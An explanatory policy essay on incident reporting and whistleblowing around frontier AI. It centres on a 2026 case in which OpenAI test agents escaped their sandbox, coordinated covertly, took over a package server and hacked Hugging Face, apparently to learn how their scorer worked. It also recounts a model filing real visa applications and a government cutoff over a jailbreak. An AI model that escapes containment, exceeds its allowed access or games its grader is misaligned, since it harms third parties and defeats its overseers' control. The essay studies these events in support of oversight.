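# When technical experts withhold alarming AI incident findings from governments

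## The problem: dangerous findings and officials who may mishandle them

The people who build and test the most capable AI systems usually learn about dangerous behaviour in them before any government does. They then have to decide what to tell officials, in how much detail and how soon. Some withhold findings to protect themselves or their employer, and others because they expect officials to respond foolishly. Intelligence agencies have faced a similar decision for decades. It became pressing for AI companies in the summer of 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems during an internal test.

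### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use tools on its own) must exploit a specific software flaw and retrieve a string of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities and kept the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without open internet access.

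The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied some private data, which nobody had told them to do. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Part of the explanation is that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

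The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. It described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but neither it nor OpenAI knew whose model was responsible. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

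| Date (2026) | Inside OpenAI | Outside OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to ExploitGym agents using the package server as a message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | |
| 5–7 July | Responders find that agents have seized administrator rights over the server, take it offline and add protections; testing resumes on 7 July | The server software's maker learns of the flaw on 6 July |
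| 11–13 July | The break-in raises no alarm | Agents move through Hugging Face's systems until the company cuts them off |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads investigators to the agents, then to the link with Hugging Face | Hugging Face learns the source on 20 July |
| 21 July | | OpenAI tells the public |

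On 27 June, responders at OpenAI knew about the message board. Eight days later, the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents still did not know that it existed or why it mattered. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concluded that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone hid them. The information did not get from a research team and an on-call desk to the people who could have stopped the tests, and government officials are much further removed from those teams.

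At the end of July, OpenAI let in three outside researchers, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days on the premises over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, although OpenAI had intended them all to work in isolation, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the flags, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR therefore concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) had said the agents were looking for the test's solutions. The explanation of motive changed in five weeks, but both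 accounts agree that agents escaped a test and broke into another company.

METR acknowledged that its view was narrow. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, and nearly all the evidence came from 7 to 13 July. The agreement covered seven questions and left out whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could redact anything not already public, though METR reported that, apart from redactions it flagged, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The researchers could not run the main model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, even though about 5% of the attacking agents ran on that model, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Outsiders must rely on OpenAI's own account of why the warnings in May and June led to no action.

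Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, know more about AI incidents than the governments that might regulate them. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in July that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to disclose the break-in, and listed what outsiders still needed to know, including whether the company had seen anything similar beforehand. It had, and the public found out by August because OpenAI chose to publish it. When Revell (2026) reported on 23 July, in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, that the White House was watching the matter, public accounts did not yet mention the message board or the events in May.

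The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* noted that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its models might have gone after government websites too, according to *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Findings, incidents and near misses

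A finding is what a technical expert has both observed and concluded about an AI system's dangerous behaviour or capability. The team saw the message board in late May, but OpenAI did not understand what it meant until much later. Experts can withhold only what they understand well enough to report, so missing an event's significance is a different mistake from recognising it and keeping quiet.

"Incident" is a looser word, and no definition of it had consensus in mid-2025. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident by its effects, as an event that caused real-world harm or could have, and calls the second kind a near miss. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA, the American agencies responsible for standards, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity, published a definition based on the AI system's conduct. Their *Key Practices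 for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the US administration's term for advanced AI) defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator set, whether or not outsiders are harmed. If an attacker tricked the agent with planted instructions, the agencies count the action as instructed and look for a primary cause other than the agent's conduct. They define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

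The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The July break-in was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. A control incident can also happen without a cybersecurity incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic, another frontier developer, in which a model's practice copy of a US visa form failed to load. The model found the real form on a live State Department site and filed 20 incomplete applications over several months. It had clearly left the task its operator set, although it didn't hack anything.

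Whether an event is labeled a near miss can depend on the definition used. In early May an OpenAI agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, which is a near miss under both the federal definition and one based on harm to people or outside companies. In late June agents seized administrator rights over that server. This is a control incident under the federal definition, but probably still a near miss under the harm-based one, since only OpenAI's own equipment was affected. An expert can choose the milder label in good faith, but an official who reads "near miss" will probably stop reading sooner.

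### How experts withhold, and why

Withholding means keeping a finding from officials, and it takes four forms:

- Silence: a researcher sees an agent leave its sandbox, closes the hole and writes nothing down for anyone outside the company.
- Delay: a company has the main facts in June and holds them until its full analysis is ready in October.
- Softening: "the agent took administrator rights" becomes "the agent used tools in unexpected ways".
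- Misrouting: a team reports the software flaw to the software's maker, and no official ever reads about the agent that exploited it.

Accusations of delay can easily be unfair. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company discovered this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, according to the dates Hoefer gives. Slow detection is a failing, and the police had reason to be angry about it, but only the time between discovering the tip and reporting it to them could count as withholding.

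Experts withhold findings for several reasons. The one specific to this subject is fear of overreaction, meaning an official response that does more harm than it prevents. A researcher with this fear may be quite sure of the finding but doubt that officials will handle it well.

Doubt about the evidence is a more familiar reason for withholding findings, and the Hugging Face case gives it some support. METR's team began with about 285 transcripts, later received a set of nearly 1,200, and substantially revised its report after each return visit. Anyone who had briefed a minister on the agents' motives in July would have had to correct the briefing. But the uncertainty was about why the agents acted as they did and how many took part. That is a reason to leave those points open in an early report, but a much weaker reason to send no report.

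Commercial or legal self-interest is another reason to withhold findings. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Arnold and Llerena add that where reporting is voluntary, the companies that report most attract the most scrutiny. Outside investigators feel a related pressure. METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with companies, and its worry about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in again, affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. The admission shows how such pressure can change a report's wording without anyone intending to mislead.

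The last motive is fear of spreading dangerous detail. A full account of how agents escaped a sandbox can also show an attacker how to repeat the escape. Specialists call this an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. It is only a limited reason for withholding findings, because an official can usually learn that an escape happened, and how serious it was, without learning the method.

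These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, since all of them can produce the same late or incomplete report. An engineer may also doubt the data, fear legal trouble and distrust the ministry at the same time, and will naturally mention the most respectable of these reasons. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* argued over why OpenAI had restricted the inquiry so tightly. One suspected a cover-up, another guessed that the company was protecting research secrets about its internal model, and a third thought it was doing both. They were all relying on the same published terms, which weren't enough to settle the argument.

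What people withhold gives a little evidence of their motive. Someone who fears releasing dangerous details should leave out the technical method but include the dates and severity. Someone protecting their own interests should first leave out the dates on which managers learned what had happened. Someone who honestly doubts the evidence should disclose the findings once it becomes stronger. By that standard, OpenAI's August report counts somewhat in the company's favour because it includes the unflattering decision of 27 June. The report isn't conclusive, because checking a motive properly requires records that the company controls.

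### How officials can respond badly

Fear of officials is not always a pretext for withholding findings, because officials can do too much. After a break-in like July's, a government might ban companies from running hacking tests on their own models, and developers would lose one of their main ways to learn what a model can do before they release it. Whether such a ban would be an overreaction depends on how many break-ins it would prevent, which nobody could have known in July.

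Officials can do too little. They might have treated the affair as a matter between two companies that were already cooperating, and left every other developer with similar weaknesses to find out alone. Officials can also exploit the finding by using the agents' methods in their own offensive operations, using the report against a company they already disliked, or citing it to support a law they wanted anyway.

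An expert who fears that officials will overreact will be tempted to tone the report down, which makes neglect more likely. Fear of neglect creates the opposite temptation, to make the report more alarming and so risk an overreaction. Neither change does much to prevent exploitation, which depends more on who receives the finding and what details come with it.

Intelligence analysts faced these problems earlier because their position is so similar. They turn evidence that policymakers usually cannot check into estimates, which are formal judgements about uncertain matters. Policymakers may mobilise an army because of an estimate, ignore it, or quote only the parts that suit them. Analysts have distorted their judgements in anticipation of these responses, and leaders have pressed them to do so. The profession calls both politicization, the manipulation of an estimate to reflect policy preferences.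 Unlike analysts, who work for the government they inform, most AI researchers who make an alarming finding work for a company that the government could punish for it.

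## What companies must report and what employees may report

An AI company that makes an alarming finding usually has no legal duty to tell a government about it. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad requirement in the United States to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it has caused concrete harm, though some rules written for other purposes might apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. Neither rule depends on how dangerous the model is. A bill before Congress would require reports of behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Six companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, but its commitments are not statutory.

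### The reporting duties

Three American states and the European Union have created reporting duties specifically for advanced AI. The table's state entries are based on the legal texts: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. The entry for the EU's incident duty draws on Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. The more detailed EU deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, has summarised these deadlines.

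| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European AI Office |
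| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition | Same definition | "Serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on severity |
| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same | The Code's shortest deadline is 2 days |
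| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so a dangerous event outside that definition does not trigger it.

In all three states, every frontier developer must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to. For them, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York originally set its maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A $1 million fine probably won't decide whether a company reports, but an attorney general's lawsuit and the publicity it brings might.

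The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that one occurred, so a company there gains no time by delaying its own conclusion.

The states' report forms are short and cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. Developers may amend a report as they learn more, so a company that knows it has had a critical safety incident, but not why, has no legal excuse to wait for the full analysis. The EU Code similarly calls for an initial report, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

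All three states exempt these reports from public-records requests and let the receiving offices pass them on. California's emergency office may send them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets, public safety and national security. A developer that trusts this office but fears that Washington would overreact cannot control whether the office forwards its report.

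The statutes are stricter about downplaying a risk than about staying silent. Each forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company with no duty to report an event could still break the law by describing it misleadingly, so a cautious lawyer might well advise it to say nothing.

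Officials may also learn of an event more slowly, through the summaries that large developers must send California of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Events like those of July belong in such an assessment, but the company decides what to assess and writes the summary.

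### Was the break-in a critical safety incident?

The three states use the same four categories of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
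4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

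The first three categories require harm that has already happened. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not fall under the first category. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena analyzed that category in July, before OpenAI and METR published detailed accounts. The August evidence changes part of their analysis.

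The unreleased model that did most of the work almost certainly counts as a frontier model. The definition covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those the public has never used.

The agents clearly got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear whether they used deception. Exploiting a software flaw isn't deception in the ordinary sense, and Arnold and Llerena noted that public reports in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their efforts. The agents may simply have used every means available to solve the task.

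METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, which makes deception more plausible. If the agents wanted to pass off computed flags as the results of real exploits, they were at least preparing to deceive OpenAI. The company's lawyers could answer that preparing to deceive is different from deceiving, and that no scorer was checking for real exploits.

SB 53's exception for evaluations probably would not have helped OpenAI. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception aimed at the developer's controls, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets inside a sandbox. Arnold and Llerena also thought the break-in arguably fell outside the exception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running, but the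 law's text is narrower than that.

The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The agents' conduct fits the definition well, since they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the scale falls short. Arnold and Llerena considered the break-in too remote from a future event that might injure dozens of people, and noted that almost any improvement in a model's abilities could increase the possible consequences of its actions.

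The incident could reasonably be considered reportable, because the statute requires an event to demonstrate an increased risk of the harm, not to cause it. The agents attacked another company without raising an alarm at their own, and if they had attacked a hospital network, they could plausibly have caused fifty serious injuries. But a company that preferred not to report could argue in good faith that the incident was not reportable, and a court would have little guidance. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no breakout had yet clearly met the definition.

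This condition would cause problems even if the facts were less disputed. To decide whether an event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, someone has to work out how hard the escape was, whether the model would do it again with its safeguards on, and what the same behaviour could do to a more vulnerable target. An official would want a report to help answer those questions. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting is meant to produce this information, so requiring it before anyone has to report makes little sense.

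The on-call staff at OpenAI who advised on 27 June that the test need not stop would hardly have concluded that the message board raised the risk of a catastrophe. Under the present wording, their mistake about the event would also have meant that the company had no duty to report it. Because the company makes this judgment itself, it can lawfully stay silent whether its doubt is honest or self-interested.

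The server takeover was discovered between 5 and 7 July. If the law had instead covered every control incident, a 72-hour deadline starting at the discovery would have expired between 8 and 10 July, just before the break-in began. California's 15-day deadline would have expired between 20 and 22 July, about when OpenAI told the public anyway. An official who received a short notice on 10 July might not have prevented anything by the next morning, but of the two deadlines, only the 72-hour one could have given someone outside the company a chance to ask why testing had resumed.

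Other gaps in SB 53 would have mattered too. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), Gomez and colleagues compared SB 53 with the EU's AI Act and found that SB 53 has no duty to report near misses, no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, and no way to escalate a report because the harm would be irreversible. OpenAI had a run of related events between May and July, and the early ones seemed minor on their own.

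The EU's duty to report has no deception test, but it covers only serious incidents. Fischer and Presta explain that these are incidents involving death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The break-in arguably caused none of these. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches to the list, but the guidance isn't binding. OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office anyway, which judged the report insufficient and opened an inquiry. OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, according to Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) in *Global AI Governance Overview*, so it will find it harder to argue that it had no duty to report.

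### Why the duties are narrow

The reporting duty is narrow partly for political reasons. California's governor vetoed State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill on frontier models and signed SB 53 only after industry opposition had softened it. A bill with a broader duty would have produced no reports if the governor had vetoed it too. Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard to write a meaningful bill that the governor would sign, and that he still considers the law strong.

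Companies also have an argument on the merits, set out in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The Forum warns that an overly broad definition of an incident would generate so many reports that officials would struggle to spot the serious ones. If the definition were vague, companies would interpret it differently and their reports could not be compared. Governments also do not automatically gain the staff to act on the reports they receive.

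The number of reports could be large. Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs. Those runs may have been unusually bad, but developers run many tests, and even a much lower rate could overwhelm a small state office if every unsanctioned action required a formal report.

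The Forum's other main concern is that mandatory reporting could discourage voluntary sharing. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, and the Forum credits this exchange with concrete security improvements. People share near misses and warning signs they only partly understand more freely when doing so cannot lead to a fine. If telling a competitor about a strange result also triggered a duty to tell the state, a company would be tempted to keep the result to itself. The Forum therefore wants to keep near misses in voluntary channels and require reports only for events that cross a clear threshold.

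Arnold and Llerena reply that the breadth of a reporting duty should depend on how burdensome it is. Companies could be required to report many kinds of event if each report needs only a date and a paragraph, with detailed evidence required only for the worst events. They would allow a simple notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the problem. They would also let companies anonymise and aggregate some reports, and let regulators drop types of event that have become well understood. These proposals address much of the worry about volume, although someone in government would still have to read the notices and recognise the important ones.

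A short form only partly answers the worry about voluntary sharing, since a company may still fear an investigation. But the Forum's exchange has so far run among its member companies, and the Forum says it is still exploring sharing with governments. Protecting that exchange helps the companies learn from one another but does little for an official who has to decide whether a similar escape could happen elsewhere.

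Much of this disagreement confuses a broad definition with a vague one. The definition "an agent gained access to a system outside its test environment without permission" would cover far more events than the deception category and be easier to apply, because an engineer could check it against the logs. That category's present wording covers few events and is hard to interpret. The Forum's own call for definitions that companies can apply consistently is a good argument against it.

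### When the employer will not report

Even where a duty applies, officials may not find out that a company has ignored it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. (Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, is an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules.) Detecting violations therefore depends heavily on what individual researchers can safely say.

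SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who ran the ExploitGym tests would probably qualify. An engineer who maintained the package server and noticed strange traffic might not, despite being among the first able to see a problem. The statute does not mention contractors or former employees.

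A covered employee has two possible grounds for a protected report. One is reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. This standard is demanding, but it does not require that the model deceived anyone or that harm has already occurred. An employee can therefore have a protected right to report something that the company has no duty to report.

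The second ground is that the company has broken the reporting and transparency law itself. This is often easier to show, because large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Suppose a company commits in its framework to pausing a test when an agent leaves its sandbox, but managers let the test continue. An employee can report that breach without proving anything about the probability of fifty deaths.

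Whether SB 53 protects an employee's disclosure depends on who receives it. The law covers disclosures to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports and must also accept reports from the public. An employee who used the office's public form would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of lawbreaking to government agencies but not reports of a danger that breaks no law. The Attorney General's whistleblower hotline is therefore safer for employees than the public form.

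An employee who suffers retaliation has fairly strong remedies. The employee has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share disclosures each quarter with directors and officers, except those a disclosure accuses.

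Illinois gives similar protection and also covers reports to its emergency agency. Its amended Whistleblower Act protects any employee, covered or not, who reports a violation of the AI law in good faith. The AI law's public-records exemption for employees' reports refers to Section 30, which concerns other legal obligations, apparently by mistake, since the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably apply the exemption as intended, but a frightened employee might want to know about the error before reporting. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law.

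The EU's rules are broader in some respects. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers employees, the self-employed, former workers and contractors' staff, and the AI Act extends it to reports of breaches of that act. These people may report inside the company or go directly to an authority. They may go public if an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. No employment contract can waive these rights. But the directive protects only reports of breaches, so a researcher still has to connect the finding to something the law forbids or requires. If an escape is not a "serious incident", failing to report it isn't a breach, and the researcher would need another ground, such as a failure to manage the model's risks.

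The United States has no equivalent federal protection for AI workers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would create one. PolicySoup's page tracking the bill still listed it in committee in July 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed only one as enacted by 3 August, a law against non-consensual intimate images.

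The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Workers who won a retaliation case would get their job back, along with double back pay, interest and compensation. Workers could not sign away these rights in a contract, and employers could not force the dispute into arbitration first.

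In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but identify several weaknesses. The most serious weakness is in what a worker may report. The bill protects reports of violations of federal law, certain security lapses, and a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. For the last of these, a worker would need to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, but the bill does not define an appropriate response. If an employee had gone to Congress on 8 July, three days before the break-in began, OpenAI could have argued that the protections it had just added to the package server were an appropriate response.

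The bill also doesn't cover violations of state law, which contains nearly all American reporting duties. Someone who told a federal agency that a company had broken SB 53 would have to rely on California law for protection. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to cover state AI laws. They also want it to protect workers' shares and immigration status, since the threat of losing unvested equity or a visa can keep a person quiet without any formal punishment.

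### What confidentiality agreements can still block

Grassley's main complaint is about contracts. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deters current and former employees from coming forward. Gitau and colleagues observe that the bill would stop employers from enforcing such an agreement after a protected disclosure, but would not stop them from writing one that discourages disclosure. Such an agreement could still keep employees quiet, because many people will obey a threatening contract without asking a lawyer whether it is enforceable.

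SB 53 forbids companies to make or enforce any contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, but an agreement can still restrict what the employee tells everyone else. SB 53's whistleblower rules would not protect a covered employee in California who warned a journalist, an outside safety researcher or another AI company. If an OpenAI employee had phoned Hugging Face on 12 July to say that the intruders were OpenAI's agents, the rules would not have protected that employee, even though the call might have done more immediate good than any report to an official.

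Outside evaluators have even weaker protection. They often see the most alarming behaviour before release, and may notice that a company has reported test results selectively. But a researcher at an organisation such as METR is not an employee of the company whose model is under test, so SB 53's protections for covered employees do not apply. The federal bill would not help much either, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, and Gitau and colleagues note that evaluators often test models under partnerships in which the developer does not pay them. The evaluator's own organisation could not punish the researcher for a protected report, but the developer could still withdraw the whole organisation's access or sue over a broken confidentiality agreement.

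Federal trade-secret law gives any individual immunity from trade-secret claims for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover someone who reports a frightening result without suspecting a violation.

From 2028, large AI developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the safety and transparency rules in the state's AI law. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, require on-site review and impose confidentiality. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report. The law gives auditors no separate way to tell the state about a dangerous capability they find that is unrelated to compliance.

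Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects people who report fraud at public companies. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the worker was employed by a public company's private subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court held that it also covered contractors' employees.

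Developers could respond to such a change by inviting fewer evaluators, and METR's concern about discouraging invitations suggests that this risk is real. Protecting only confidential reports to officials would reduce the risk, because developers could still prevent evaluators from publishing company secrets. Some risk would remain, because a company may worry more about reports to regulators than about publicity.

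## How governments reacted to AI findings in 2026

Events in 2026 provide some evidence on whether officials overreact to AI findings, as an expert might fear. In June the US government cut off two of Anthropic's models because of a flaw that another company had found in one of them. In October the White House told all AI companies to report incidents, after Anthropic disclosed several of its own. The Hugging Face break-in led to an inquiry in Brussels and a lawsuit in California. These responses differed greatly in speed and in the burden they imposed. The most abrupt, the June cutoff, affected a company that hadn't reported the flaw.

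### The export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June. The company built it on Mythos 5, a restricted model with strong hacking abilities, and added safeguards to keep ordinary users away from those abilities. Within days, the government heard of a way around the safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a person close to the White House told the news outlet Semafor that the warning came from Amazon, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with the administration. Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing, would not confirm the details.

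At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. The programmer Simon Willison, who ran a script that tried Fable about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm. His *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records the times and quotes the company's response.

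Access returned in stages. OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) collects press reports from 26 and 27 June that describe a limited release of Mythos 5 to some American companies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers began to regain access on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The public had been without Fable 5 for about 18 days.

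Anthropic argued that the flaw did not matter much. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of what the company called a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (a jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic said that new releases would essentially stop if the government held every company to this standard. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

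David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI czar and by then co-chair of the President's council of science advisers, defended the order on 13 June. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. He said it would lift the order once Anthropic patched the flaw. He rejected the claim that the flaw was minor, arguing that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so a way past its safeguards had to be serious. Sacks was well connected, but his account was second-hand, based on what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government.

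The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. A company would decline to withdraw a product over a flaw it thought trivial, and an official who thought the flaw serious would call that a refusal. They disagree mainly about how much of Mythos's ability the flaw exposed. Anthropic's answer can at least be checked, because anyone with the Amazon paper could try the same tasks on other models.

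Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, read the paper and sided with Anthropic. She said the research was not a jailbreak and showed abilities that defenders need. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reported her view that the order hurt the country's own defence. Anthropic chose her to read the paper, but her assessment is still better evidence than the government offered in public. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote of "vaguely specified national security concerns", and Commerce had still not explained them by the time the controls ended, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

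Officials may also have had a reason they didn't give. A source told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic replied that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the Fable flaw. If the suspicion was the main reason, the Amazon finding only triggered the order. That should worry anyone deciding whether to report a flaw, because they cannot know what other concerns officials have.

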